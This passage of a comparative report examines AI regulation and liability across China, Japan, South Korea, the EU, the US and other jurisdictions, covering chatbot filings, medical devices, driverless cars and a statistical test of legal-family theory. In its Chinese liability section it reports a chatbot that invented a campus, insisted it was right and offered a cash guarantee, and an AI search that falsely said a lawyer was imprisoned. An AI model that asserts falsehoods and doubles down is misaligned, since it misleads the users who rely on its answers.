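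### Launching a chatbot in China

China's main rules for offering a chatbot to the public are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which the Cyberspace Administration and six other regulators issued in July 2023, according to the Library of Congress' *China* (2023). They took effect that August and cover services offered to the public in mainland China, but not internal tools or research.

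A service needs a security assessment and a filing if it has "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity", meaning that it could influence what people think or help them organise. In practice, that includes almost any chatbot open to everyone. The company has to go through these steps:

1. **Check the training data.** The company draws a random sample of at least 4,000 items, and at least 96% must be free of illegal or "unhealthy" information, according to CADE's *Overview of AI policy in 15 jurisdictions*, a guide by a civil-society project. A sample of 4,000 could therefore contain no more than 160 bad items. The risks to look for include discrimination and content that undermines "socialist core values".
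2. **Test the answers.** The company puts at least 1,000 questions to the model, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. It also has to show that the model refuses nearly all the questions it should refuse, without refusing too many harmless ones.
3. **File with the provincial office.** The company sends its assessment report to the local cyberspace authority, along with its user agreement, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions. Officials can then test the model themselves.
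4. **Wait for the national regulator.** The provincial office passes the file to the Cyberspace Administration, which decides whether the filing is complete.
5. **Display the number.** Once the service is live, the company must show the model's name and filing number prominently.

The numerical tests come from a February 2024 technical document. Officials have since used it as the basis for a national standard, according to a translator's note in *Cybersecurity Technology*, published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Both texts are formally recommendations, but a company that ignored them would have trouble completing its filing.

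A developer that builds an app on someone else's filed model only has to register with the local office, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China announced registered generative AI service information*.

### When a filing works like a licence

Chinese officials call this procedure a filing (*bei'an*), not a licence. The distinction matters legally because, under China's 2003 Administrative Licensing Law, a ministry cannot create a new licence through its own rules. India's short-lived 2024 permission rule had a similar weakness. Going by its name, the Chinese procedure would be at step 2 on the prior-control scale.

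In practice, filing works much more like step 5. Baidu, the Chinese search company, kept its chatbot Ernie Bot in limited testing for months and opened it to everyone on 31 August 2023, after regulators cleared it. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, warns that the regulator may take down public services that have not filed, especially those with many users or those that generate illegal content. App stores must also check compliance before they list a service. A company that launched its chatbot on the day it filed would therefore risk having it taken down.

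The regulator accepts many filings. Cui (2025) reported in China Daily that 64 services had filed by December 2023 and 302 a year later. The total was 748 by the end of 2025, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The Cyberspace Administration's latest notice, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), gives totals of 1,245 filed services and 955 registered apps as of 31 October 2026. There were therefore 497 new filings in the first ten months of 2026, compared with 446 in all of 2025.

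These totals show that approval is common, but not how hard it is to get, because the regulator does not publish refusals or waiting times. A company may also drop a risky feature before it files, which a count of accepted services would not show.

China's filing system has large gaps as a way to catch dangerous AI. A developer can publish a downloadable model without filing, as long as nobody uses it to run a public service in China. The tests mainly check for forbidden content, so a model that is very good at hacking could pass.

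The CV-ranking tool from the section on the EU would probably fall outside the filing rule too, because an employer would use it internally. China's personal-data law would still require the employer to assess the risks before using software to evaluate applicants. This is a step 3 duty, similar to the one Britain retained from EU law.

### Who pays when a Chinese chatbot is wrong

On 29 June 2025, a man named Liang asked a chatbot about applying to a university. It described a campus that did not exist. When he objected, it insisted it was right and offered him 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) if it was wrong. After he showed it the university's admissions information, the chatbot admitted the mistake and suggested he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He did, asking for 9,999 yuan.

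He lost. The court held that an AI system cannot make a binding promise, because it is not a legal person and the company had not used it to make an offer. The more important question was whether he had to prove fault. Zhejiang's legal newspaper 浙江法治报, in *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉* (2026), sets out why the court treated the chatbot as a service and not as a product subject to strict liability:

- It has no single, specific use and no workable standard for inspecting its quality.
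- Its output is not usually highly dangerous.
- The company cannot foresee or control each answer well enough.
- Strict liability could hold back the AI industry.

Under the fault rule, the court asked whether the company had taken reasonable care. The company had put clear warnings in the app and used common industry methods, such as having the model look up sources before answering. Liang also had no evidence that he had missed a chance to apply or lost anything else. That lack of evidence would have defeated him under most liability rules, so the case is a poor guide to how someone with a serious injury would fare. CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026), a commentary by two lawyers, leaves open what a developer would owe if false output led to mental harm or death.

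CTILS also reports that the court counted the company's completed security filings as evidence of care. Complying with safety rules therefore helped the company, whereas in the EU a breach of such rules helps the claimant.

Under the fault rule, the court also imposed a stricter duty for output that the law bans, which is the content the state most wants to control. Cheng Xiao, a law professor at Tsinghua University who commented on the case in the Zhejiang newspaper, reads this as a duty to achieve a result, so a company is at fault as soon as its chatbot produces banned material. For an ordinary false answer, the company only has to take reasonable steps.

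Li Xiaoliang, a lawyer in Nanjing, had a stronger case against Baidu. Its AI search falsely stated that he had been sentenced to three years in prison, next to a photograph of him in his lawyer's robes. The false story kept reappearing despite his repeated complaints. Baidu argued that such errors were unpredictable and that technology is neutral. The courts still found it at fault for defamation, according to Legal Daily's *【法治舆情】舆论关注“人工智能大模型名誉侵权第一案”* (2026). But they refused his claim for money, citing the early stage of the technology and Baidu's later efforts to fix the problem. Developers have little financial reason to be more careful if they can lose such cases without paying compensation.

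Chinese judgments don't bind later courts, although Sixth Tone's *AI Developer Not Liable for Hallucination Errors* described the Hangzhou ruling as establishing a precedent. Covington's *China GenAI Litigation Update* (2026) found that judges had split in cases over infringing output. Some held the service liable regardless of what it could have done to prevent the infringement, while others considered whether it was at fault.

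On 7 September 2026 the Supreme People's Court gave lower courts a common rule by issuing 24 articles of guidance on AI disputes, presented in *最高法发布《关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见》* (2026). According to *以人为本智能向善* (2026), in the court newspaper 人民法院报, courts must require fault unless a law expressly provides for strict liability or presumes fault. When a chatbot defames someone or exposes private information, the company is liable if it fails to act promptly after the victim complains.

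Liu Yan (2026), in *最高法发布首部涉人工智能司法裁判规则文件*, reports that under guidance from China's Supreme People's Court, a developer that denies copyright infringement must give evidence about its training data once the copyright owner has shown that the AI system produced something very similar to the protected work. The court reasoned that nobody else can obtain this evidence. In many injury claims, too, only the developer can obtain the relevant evidence, but the reports of the guidance mention no similar rule for those claims.

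China is therefore at the bottom of the liability scale for most harm from chatbots, but its Civil Code makes manufacturers of physical products liable for defects without proof of fault. If Ana's exercise machine had injured her in Shanghai, she would have had a much better claim than Liang.

### Japan's law without fines

Japan's parliament passed the AI Promotion Act in May 2025. The Act sets up a headquarters under the prime minister to plan national AI policy and requires the government to support research, computing facilities and training. Companies must cooperate with government measures, but the Act doesn't require them to test, register or disclose anything before they release an AI system.

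Prabhakar and colleagues list the tools of Japan's AI Promotion Act as guidance, requests for information and public disclosure, with no penalties for private firms. If an AI system violates people's rights, officials can investigate, advise the company and publish what they find. In January 2026, for example, the Cabinet Office asked X to stop its chatbot Grok from producing sexualised images of real people, a request X could have refused without risking a fine under the Act.

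Japan is at step 0 for the hiring tool, the public chatbot and the most capable models, but that score may understate the government's influence. Japanese ministries have long used *gyōsei shidō* ("administrative guidance"), in which officials ask a company to change its behaviour but don't order it to. A company that depends on the same ministry for permits or contracts has good reason to agree. Since 1994, however, a statute has barred officials from punishing a company for declining. A foreign AI developer with few ties to the ministries may also feel little pressure.

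The Act also does not change civil liability. Under the Civil Code, a victim generally has to prove that the defendant acted intentionally or carelessly. Since 1995, a separate law has made manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of carelessness, but it covers only movable physical goods. If Ana bought her machine in Osaka, she would have to prove that it was defective, but if she used only a phone app, she would probably have to prove carelessness.

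Japan's government left the existing liability rules as they were and added no binding rules that AI systems must meet before release, so Japan has not chosen lawsuits in place of regulation.

### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act almost unopposed in December 2024, and most of the Act came into force on 22 January 2026. Much of the Act promotes the industry by supporting data centres, training and small companies. The rest sets duties for three kinds of AI.

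A company must tell users in advance that a service uses generative AI, and must label the output. The label must be especially clear if the output could pass for a real person or event. These duties are at step 1.

**High-impact AI.** The Act lists uses that can seriously affect people's lives, safety or rights, such as medical care, energy supply, loan decisions and hiring. The developer of the CV-ranking tool would first have to check whether it falls on this list, and could ask the science ministry to confirm. If it does, the developer would need a plan for managing risks, a way to explain results as far as is technically possible, protection for users, human supervision, and records of all this. These binding duties are at step 3. Companies must also make an effort to get their systems certified and to assess effects on fundamental rights, but the Act doesn't require them to achieve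 either.

Developers of the most advanced models trained with at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations must assess and reduce risks throughout each model's life and report the results to the ministry. These models are also at step 3.

South Korea's maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000, a tiny fraction of the maximum under the EU's AI Act. The ministry can fine a company that fails to tell users about the AI, a large foreign company that appoints no local representative, or a company that disobeys an order to fix or stop a violation. If the developer of the hiring tool skipped its risk plan, the ministry would have to order it to comply before fining it.

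The government also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year, which runs to late January 2027. The duties still applied, so South Korea had binding rules on hiring tools almost two years before the EU's are due to begin, though with little to enforce them.

The Basic Act gives injured people no new right to compensation, but South Korea's Product Liability Act is more generous to them than Japan's. Since 2018, courts have had to presume that a product was defective and that the defect caused the injury if the victim shows that the injury happened during normal use, that the manufacturer controlled its cause, and that such injuries don't ordinarily happen without a defect. Ana would not have to explain how the software chose the weight. If the manufacturer had known about the defect and done nothing, and her injury was serious, the court could award up to three times her loss.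 But the law covers physical goods, so someone harmed by a stand-alone chatbot would usually have to prove fault.

### Spread across the whole scale

| | China | Japan | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public chatbot | 5 in practice | 0 | 1 |
| Hiring tool | 3, under data-protection law | 0 | 3 |
| Most capable models | 5 in practice, if open to the public | 0 | 3 |
| Harm from stand-alone software | Usually fault | Usually fault | Usually fault |
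| Injury from a physical product | Defect, not fault | Defect, not fault | Defect, which a court may have to presume |

In the 1999 survey of business entry, the three countries required almost the same number of steps to open a company. Their rules for public chatbots now span the full prior-control scale, so they differ from one another at least as much as any two legal families could.

The gap for the most capable models is still three steps without China, which could reasonably be excluded as part of a separate socialist family. South Korea is level with the EU at step 3, and Japan is level with the United Kingdom and India at step 0. Knowing only that Japan and South Korea belong to the German branch would not have been enough to predict either score.

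The three countries differ much less on liability. All three usually require fault for harm caused by stand-alone software but only a defect for harm caused by physical goods. England makes a similar distinction, so this doesn't separate civil-law from common-law countries either.

China comes closest to the pattern predicted for a civil-law country, with approval required before release and weak liability claims afterwards. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* (2025), a study of how to classify AI laws, instead groups China with the United States because both aimed rules at particular technologies, such as generative AI, while the EU, Canada and Brazil combined such rules with rules for particular uses. Each group contains both a common-law country and a civil-law or socialist one.

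### Censorship, industry and foreign models

Control of information explains the Chinese system better than German law does. Providers must file a service if it could influence public opinion, whether or not it could injure anyone. That wording comes from 2018 rules on security assessments for internet services, written four years before ChatGPT. The regulator's main work is policing what people can read online. Xiaotong Sun, in the University of Turku's *One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths*, likewise attributes China's approach to its aim of keeping society stable while the technology advances.

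Taiwan is a useful check on this explanation. It still uses the German-style code that the Communists abolished on the mainland, so its private law is more directly linked to Germany's than mainland China's is. Its AI Basic Act, passed in December 2025, sets out principles but contains no approval system or fines. Taiwan is a democracy without China's internet censorship, which fits the contrast in their AI rules much better than their shared legal inheritance does.

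The Japanese government's main worry was that the country was falling behind. Officials pointed to low use of AI and weak private investment, and said they wanted Japan to be the easiest place in the world to develop and use it. Industrial policy explains both the spending and the lack of fines. Japan doesn't require permission before an AI system is released, so it doesn't fit the prediction that civil-law countries license AI. A defender of legal origins theory could argue, perhaps rightly, that the style of policy still fits, because the prime minister leads the plan and La Porta and colleagues associate that kind of state direction with civil law.

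South Korea had the same industrial aims but ended up with binding duties. EU influence probably explains part of the difference, since the list of high-impact uses, the human oversight duties and the local representatives for foreign firms all closely resemble provisions in EU law. But Korean legislators introduced their first AI bills in 2020, before the European Commission proposed the AI Act. They also left out the EU's bans and large fines, and their computing threshold matches the one in President Biden's 2023 order and California's SB 53, which is higher than the EU's.

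## Medical devices and self-driving cars

Comparing countries' general AI laws can mislead, because countries may worry about different products as well as regulate them differently. Looking at one product across several countries avoids much of this problem. Diagnostic AI tools and self-driving cars suit this approach because they can injure people and both civil-law and common-law governments already regulate them in detail. The United States has more central control than the EU over medical AI, but less over cars.

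### An eye test on two continents

LumineticsCore is an AI system that checks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can blind people with diabetes. Staff at an ordinary clinic photograph the patient's eyes, and the software decides whether the patient should see an eye specialist. No doctor has to interpret the photographs. An Iowa company, IDx, developed the system under the name IDx-DR.

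To sell it in the United States, IDx needed permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the federal agency for medicines and medical devices. The FDA names three routes by which AI devices legally reach the American market:

- For 510(k) clearance, a company shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale, known as the predicate. It often doesn't need a clinical trial.
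- De Novo classification is for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk and no predicate. Once the FDA has accepted one, later devices can use it as their predicate.
- Premarket approval is for the riskiest devices, such as pacemakers. The company has to show that the device is safe and effective, usually with clinical trials.

No predicate existed for software that made this diagnosis by itself, so IDx took the De Novo route. It tested the system on 900 people with diabetes at 10 clinics. The software correctly identified about 87% of those who had more than mild retinopathy and about 90% of those who didn't. The FDA gave permission in April 2018. Two years later, a competitor, Eyenuk, obtained 510(k) clearance for a similar product by comparing it with IDx-DR.

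IDx already had a CE mark for the system in Europe. Under the EU's current Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, software that informs a diagnosis is at least in class IIa, the second-lowest of four risk classes. A notified body has to certify devices in that class or higher. The manufacturer chooses and pays the body, which reviews the clinical evidence, issues a certificate for up to five years and does yearly checks.

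Public authorities supervise the notified bodies, and expert panels advise on some of the riskiest devices, but no authority has to approve the eye test itself. The test is therefore at step 4 of the prior-control scale in the EU and at step 5 in the United States, the reverse of the legal-family prediction. The gap was wider before 2021, when EU law let manufacturers assess a lot of diagnostic software themselves.

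Other countries don't divide by legal family either. In Canada, China and South Korea, a government agency decides whether to approve riskier devices, while Britain accepts the EU's CE mark. Scandals explain more of the history. Congress introduced FDA review of devices in 1976, after the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device, injured thousands of women. The EU tightened its rules after a French company that held a notified body's certificate sold breast implants filled with industrial silicone.

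### What FDA permission requires

The FDA's list of authorised AI devices had 1,614 entries after its update of 4 September 2026, about three-quarters of them for radiology, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026). *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026) reports that none of them used generative AI. In August the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to evaluate generative devices before release and monitor them afterwards. Both American and European rules depend on the purpose the maker declares, so a general chatbot usually needs no review under either, even if people ask it about a rash.

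Central permission can be fairly easy to get. Most AI devices used the FDA's 510(k) route, which tests how closely a product resembles an older one, called a predicate. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, could link only 34 of those 1,357 devices to registered prospective trials, which follow patients forward in time. Only three had studies of outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as deaths or hospital readmissions. Lunde partly blames the use of predicates. A European notified body might ask for more evidence than the FDA in a particular case, even though the European system is one step lower on the scale.

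FDA approval can also protect a manufacturer from lawsuits. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that premarket approval blocks most state-law claims that a device should have had a safer design. Most AI devices go through 510(k) clearance instead, which generally gives no such protection, so people can still sue over them. For the riskiest devices, though, the United States, a common-law country, has replaced much of its liability with licensing. A notified body's certificate does not protect European manufacturers from liability in this way.

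### AI prescribing in Utah

Utah normally lets only licensed professionals prescribe medicines. Since 2024, a state office for AI policy has been able to relax such rules for one company at a time, if the agency that regulates the profession agrees. In January 2026, the state announced that it would let the company Doctronic use AI to renew prescriptions. On 5 October, Nolla Health began using AI to issue new prescriptions for mild and moderate acne.

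Nolla's pilot moves from review before a prescription goes out to review afterwards. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), it has three stages:

1. For the first 100 patients, a physician has to approve each prescription before the patient gets it.
2. For the next stage, which covers 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions alone and a physician reviews them daily.
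3. After that, physicians check a sample every week.

The state's general description, on the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* page, is stricter in places. Two physicians must approve every prescription in the first stage. To advance, the AI must agree with physicians at least 95% of the time and never miss a case it should refuse. It can choose only from a short list of creams and gels, and it cannot prescribe to patients who are pregnant, under 18 or severely affected.

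About three months after the Doctronic pilot launched, a practitioner still had to authorise every renewal, according to the office's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* update. The office later raised the requirement for reaching the second stage from 250 renewals in total to 250 for each group of medicines. In April, physicians on the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that the board had learned of the agreement only afterwards, and the Utah Department of Commerce (2026) promised to involve the board more.

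Utah's arrangement is at step 5 because a company that used AI to prescribe without an agreement would break state law. It also keeps liability in place, so patients can still sue for malpractice. Each prescription carries a licensed physician's name, and the company must either buy insurance that covers the AI or show that it can pay claims itself. Such insurance addresses the judgment-proof problem in Shavell's theory.

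The pilot may need federal permission too. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive its own rules but not federal ones. If Nolla's system counts as a medical device, the FDA may have had to review it before the pilot began.

### Selling a car

Cars fit the prediction better. Under a 1966 law, American manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration writes the standards but doesn't approve models before sale. It tests some cars after they reach the market, investigates complaints and can order recalls.

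These standards mostly concern the vehicle's equipment, such as brakes and airbags, and hardly cover how well software drives. Tesla could therefore release its driver-assistance software to American customers without first seeking the agency's approval. In December 2023, after the agency investigated a series of crashes, Tesla recalled about two million cars to strengthen the warnings in its Autopilot system. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami ordered the company to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages, over a fatal 2019 crash that involved Autopilot.

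In the EU, a carmaker needs *type approval* before it can sell a model. A national authority, such as the Netherlands' RDW, has the design tested and decides whether to approve it. If it does, the carmaker can sell the model throughout the EU. Tesla had to apply to RDW before it could offer European drivers the more advanced driver-assistance software that Americans were already using.

An ordinary car is at step 3 in the United States and step 5 in the EU, and American courts deal with many of the failures. This comes close to the evidence that would best support the prediction. But it depends on comparing only those two places:

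| | The manufacturer certifies its own cars | A public authority approves each model |
|---|---|---|
| Common law | United States, Canada | United Kingdom, India, Australia |
| Civil law | South Korea | Germany, France, Japan |

Three of these five common-law countries require approval, as do three of the four civil-law ones. Trade explains the exceptions more easily than legal tradition does. Canadian and American factories build cars for a shared market. South Korea dropped type approval in 2003, after promising the United States in a 1998 trade deal to let manufacturers certify their own cars. When Britain left the EU, it kept the approval system it had shared with the rest of Europe.

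### Taking the driver out

The United States relies even less on self-certification when a car has no driver. California requires a permit from its Department of Motor Vehicles to test a self-driving car with a human at the wheel, another to test without one, and a third to offer the car to the public. A company that wants to charge fares also needs permission from the state's Public Utilities Commission.

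The state can withdraw these permits quickly. In October 2023, a car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to the company Cruise. The taxi hit her too and dragged her about six metres. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later, and the company's owner, General Motors, gave up the taxi business the following year. Texas had long regulated such companies lightly, but in 2025 it too passed a law requiring state authorisation for commercial driverless services.

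Germany's law on autonomous driving came into force in July 2021. The federal motor authority must approve the vehicle, and a state authority must approve the area where it will operate. A human "technical supervisor", who can work remotely, must be able to switch off the automated system. But nobody had launched a fully autonomous passenger service in Europe by October 2026, according to the London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who’s driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026).

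The UK also chose approval. Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the transport secretary can authorise a vehicle that can drive safely and legally with nobody watching the road. Official safety principles must aim for cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". This part of the Act was not yet in force in late 2026. *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026), by the law firm CMS, gives the second half of 2027 as the expected date.

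A separate British permit for driverless taxis and buses has been available since 15 May 2026, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026). The central government grants it, but in London the city's transport authority must also consent. When Uber and the British company Wayve started carrying paying passengers there on 3 September, they operated without this permit and kept a licensed driver in every car. Popa (2026), in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*, found that no operator in London had completed even the first stage of the permit process.

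California, Germany and the UK all put driverless taxis at step 5. A likely reason is that all three already license human drivers, so when software replaces the driver, the company needs a permit instead. Utah's prescribing pilot fits this explanation, since prescribing also requires a licence. Recruiters don't usually need a licence, so governments have no existing requirement to extend to hiring software, which could explain why many leave developers to assess their own hiring tools.

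The three places differ more in who pays for a crash:

| | Who pays when a driverless car injures someone | What the victim must prove |
|---|---|---|
| California | The company at fault, which must show that it can cover $5 million in claims | Usually carelessness or a defect |
| Germany | The vehicle's keeper, usually through compulsory insurance | That the vehicle's operation caused the injury |
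| United Kingdom | The vehicle's insurer, which can recover the money from whoever was responsible | That the vehicle caused the accident while driving itself |

German law has made the keeper of a vehicle, usually its owner, strictly liable since 1909. For autonomous driving, it doubles the usual cap on this liability to €10 million for deaths and injuries in one accident. Victims can claim more if they prove fault. Germany and California both require prior approval, but victims have less to prove in Germany.

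The British rule comes from the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, which Simmons & Simmons' *Liability to Licensing* (2026) describes as already in force. The rule covers only vehicles that the government has recognised as self-driving. In Wayve's current taxis, the human driver remains legally responsible for the journey.

### Earlier comparisons of Europe and America

Researchers were comparing American and European risk regulation long before either had AI laws. The largest such comparison appears in *The Reality of Precaution* (2011), which the legal scholar Jonathan Wiener edited with three colleagues. The book combines detailed case studies with a random sample of 100 risks from a list of nearly 3,000. For each risk in the sample, its contributors scored whether Europe or the United States had been more precautionary in each year from 1970 to 2004.

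On average, they found no significant difference between European and American precaution. They found a modest shift towards greater European precaution from about 1990, but the most common result for a single risk was no change. In the case studies, Europe was more precautionary about genetically modified food and hormones in beef, while the United States was more precautionary about new medicines and fine particles in the air.

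In *The Politics of Precaution* (2012), the political scientist David Vogel found a sharper change in how each side had handled a series of health, safety and environmental risks since 1960. Until about 1990, the United States usually adopted the stricter rules, for instance by restricting aerosol sprays that damaged the ozone layer. After that, the EU more often did, as with chemicals and hazardous substances in electronics.

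Vogel gives three reasons for the change. Food scandals such as mad cow disease made Europeans demand more protection, while public pressure in the United States weakened. Republican politicians became more hostile to new regulation. EU officials also became more willing to act on uncertain evidence, while American agencies came to expect stronger proof of harm.

The random sample is better evidence of whether Europe regulates more in general, because Vogel concentrated on prominent disputes. But AI is also the subject of prominent disputes, so the politics he describes may be more relevant to it than the average over 100 risks, many of them obscure.

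Legal origin is fixed, so it can't by itself explain a reversal in which side regulates more strictly. La Porta and colleagues could reply, as they did about stock markets, that legal families respond differently to the same events. That works for a gap that widens or narrows, but it is less convincing for one that reverses. They would have to explain why American common law favoured strict rules for three decades and then stopped.

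Litigation could be the more lasting difference. In *Adversarial Legalism* (2001), the political scientist Robert Kagan drew on many comparisons of how rich democracies compensate injuries, control pollution and settle other disputes. He found that Americans rely unusually heavily on lawyers, lawsuits and the threat of large penalties. But he contrasted the United States with other democracies, including Britain, rather than common law with civil law. He argued that Americans wanted the government to protect them more but distrusted central authority, and that their divided political system encouraged them to seek that protection through the courts.

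R. Daniel Kelemen argued in *Eurolegalism* (2011) that the EU was developing a milder version of the same system. He examined securities regulation, competition law, disability rights and the growth of Europe's legal profession. He argues that the EU has too few officials to enforce its rules directly, so it writes detailed rights into law and relies on private parties and courts to enforce them. The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive fits this account well.

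Kelemen's argument can be reconciled with the finding that court procedures in the two legal families did not become more alike between 1950 and 2000. The EU can give people more rights to enforce while national courts keep the formal procedures that make lawsuits slow.

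## How well legal family sorts the cases

Seven of the twelve jurisdictions compared below have no AI-specific law that binds a developer before it releases a general chatbot or model. Three of these have civil-law systems and four have common-law systems. Legal family is somewhat better at predicting which jurisdictions have stricter rules, but that result depends on which rules count as stricter and how one counts the European Union.

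### Twelve jurisdictions on the same scales

The prior-control column shows the highest step that AI-specific law applied to a chatbot or general-purpose model on 5 December 2026. It leaves out general data-protection law and rules for cars, medical devices and hiring tools. The liability column shows what Ana would have to prove if a phone app, with no machine attached, had told her to add the 15 kilograms.

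| Jurisdiction | Legal family | Prior control | What Ana must prove | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Mostly civil | 3, for the most capable models | A defect | AI duties in force; new liability rules start on 9 December |
| China | German or socialist | 5 in practice | Usually fault | In force, formally as a filing |
| South Korea | German | 3, for the most capable models | Usually fault | In force, but no fines until at least late January 2027 |
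| Japan | German | 0 | Usually fault | Informal guidance |
| Taiwan | German | 0 | A defect | Principles in force |
| Brazil | French | 0 | A defect | AI bill pending |
| United States | Common | 2, under California law | Unsettled | State law in force; federal bills pending |
| India | Common | 1, for synthetic media | Unsettled | In force |
| United Kingdom | Common | 0 | Fault | Informal testing; liability reform under consultation |
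| Canada | Mostly common | 0 | Usually fault | Federal AI bill lapsed in 2025 |
| Australia | Common | 0 | A defect | Voluntary standard |
| Singapore | Common | 0 | Fault | Voluntary frameworks |

**Brazil** may move from 0 to roughly step 3 if its AI bill becomes law. The Senate unanimously approved the bill in December 2024 and, according to Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* (2023), sent it to the Chamber of Deputies the following March. The bill would sort AI systems by risk, require developers to document a preliminary assessment, and allow fines of up to 50 million reais or 2% of turnover.

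The president of Brazil's Chamber of Deputies had planned a vote on the AI bill for 27 May 2026, but by 21 August the vote still had no date, according to the law firm TozziniFreire's *Without A Legal Framework, ANPD And Sectoral Regulators Advance AI Regulation* (2026). *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright* (Caldero, 2026) reports that the bill was still in the Chamber in early November. If deputies change it significantly, it must return to the Senate. Brazil's consumer code already makes suppliers liable for defective goods and services without proof of fault.

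**Taiwan's** AI Basic Act sets out principles and leaves detailed rules to ministries. Its consumer law imposes liability without fault for services as well as goods, though a court can reduce the award if the provider was not careless.

**Australia** relies on existing law and a voluntary standard with ten recommended practices. In 2024 its government proposed binding rules for high-risk AI, and CADE lists licensing, registration and prior approval among the enforcement options the government considered. The government dropped the plan for separate mandatory rules in December 2025. Australian consumer law counts software as goods and makes manufacturers liable for safety defects.

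**Singapore** publishes detailed guidance, including a framework for AI agents in January 2026, but Prabhakar and colleagues found that this guidance was still non-binding in August. The country has no general law of strict product liability, so Ana would normally have to prove carelessness.

### Testing prior control

With only twelve cases, a pattern can easily arise by luck. *Fisher's exact test* measures how easily. It works like shuffling six cards marked "civil" and six marked "common", then dealing one to each jurisdiction. The *p-value* is the proportion of possible deals that would fit the prediction at least as well as the real pattern does. Researchers conventionally treat a value below 0.05 as reasonable evidence against luck.

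For example, three of the twelve jurisdictions require at least a binding self-assessment (step 3 or higher): the EU, China and South Korea. There are 220 ways to choose three jurisdictions out of twelve, and in 20 of them all three have civil-law systems. The p-value is therefore 20/220, or 0.09.

| Threshold | Civil-law jurisdictions that meet it | Common-law jurisdictions that meet it | p-value, EU counted once | p-value, EU counted as 27 |
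|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval needed (step 5) | 1 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| At least self-assessment (step 3) | 3 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 0.09 | 0.0007 |
| Any binding duty (step 1) | 3 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 0.50 | 0.02 |

China is the only case that supports the strict version of the prediction, that civil-law countries require approval. If China belongs in a separate socialist family, no case does. The result also depends on the date. On 20 June 2026, when Anthropic needed a federal licence to serve foreign nationals, each family had one jurisdiction at step 5, and the p-value would have been 0.77.

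The looser claim that civil-law countries are more likely to have any binding duty fits the cases no better. Two common-law countries, the United States and India, count as having one because of California's disclosure law and India's labelling rule. Since California is only a state, the United States could instead be scored on federal law alone. That lowers the p-value to 0.27, which is still weak evidence.

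The prediction does best at the middle threshold. This threshold matches the weaker version set out at the start, in which civil-law governments impose duties before release but let companies assess their own products, so it wasn't chosen to suit the data. On 5 December 2026, no common-law jurisdiction in the table was at step 3 or higher for general AI models, although the United States had been at step 5 for 18 days in June. A random shuffle would produce this pattern about one time in eleven, so it could be luck, but it deserves some weight.

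The pattern is also fragile. If Brazil passed its bill in roughly its present form, the p-value would fall to 0.03, so whether the pattern looks convincing can depend on when one parliament acts. Leaving out China would raise the p-value to 0.18, and adding Switzerland, a German-branch country that had no general AI law when CADE surveyed it, would raise it to 0.12.

A test with six jurisdictions in each group can detect only large differences. If four civil-law jurisdictions and one common-law jurisdiction had reached step 3, the p-value would still have been 0.12, so the test could easily miss a moderate influence of legal family. The twelve also aren't a random sample. Most were included because their AI policies or industries are prominent.

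Rules for ordinary cars provide another check, since governments settled them long before AI. Counting the EU once, two of the three civil-law jurisdictions in the earlier comparison require approval for each car model, as do three of the five common-law ones. The difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.71).

### Why the EU should count once

In the last column of the results, each EU member state is a separate case. Ireland and Cyprus join the common-law group and the other 25 join the civil-law group, so the sample grows from 12 to 38. Cyprus counts as common-law because so much of its private law is English. At the middle threshold, the p-value falls from 0.09 to 0.0007, which would normally count as very strong evidence.

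Counting the 27 EU member states separately makes the sample larger but adds no new information, because the EU negotiated one AI Act that applies in all of them. Fisher's test assumes that each case could have turned out differently from the others, but a member state cannot opt out of the Act's rules on general-purpose models.

If the 27 states had legislated separately, they would probably not all have made the same decision. During the negotiations, France, Germany and Italy wanted little more than disclosure for these models. Some of the 25 civil-law states might well have stopped at step 1 on their own.

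Counting the EU as 27 cases gives its decision too much weight, whether or not that decision supports the prediction. At the strict threshold, counting this way raises the p-value from 0.50 to 0.79, because the AI Act doesn't require approval for general-purpose models and each civil-law member state becomes another case against the prediction.

The twelve cases are not fully independent. South Korea's lawmakers borrowed from the EU's plans, so South Korea's score of 3 partly counts the EU's decision a second time. Fisher's test can't correct for this, so the evidence is probably somewhat weaker than the p-value of 0.09 suggests.

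### Testing liability

The other half of the prediction is that common-law countries leave harm to the courts, so they might be expected to make claims easier to win. The table slightly suggests the opposite. Ana could clearly claim without proving fault in three of the six civil-law jurisdictions (the EU, Brazil and Taiwan) but in only one of the six common-law ones (Australia).

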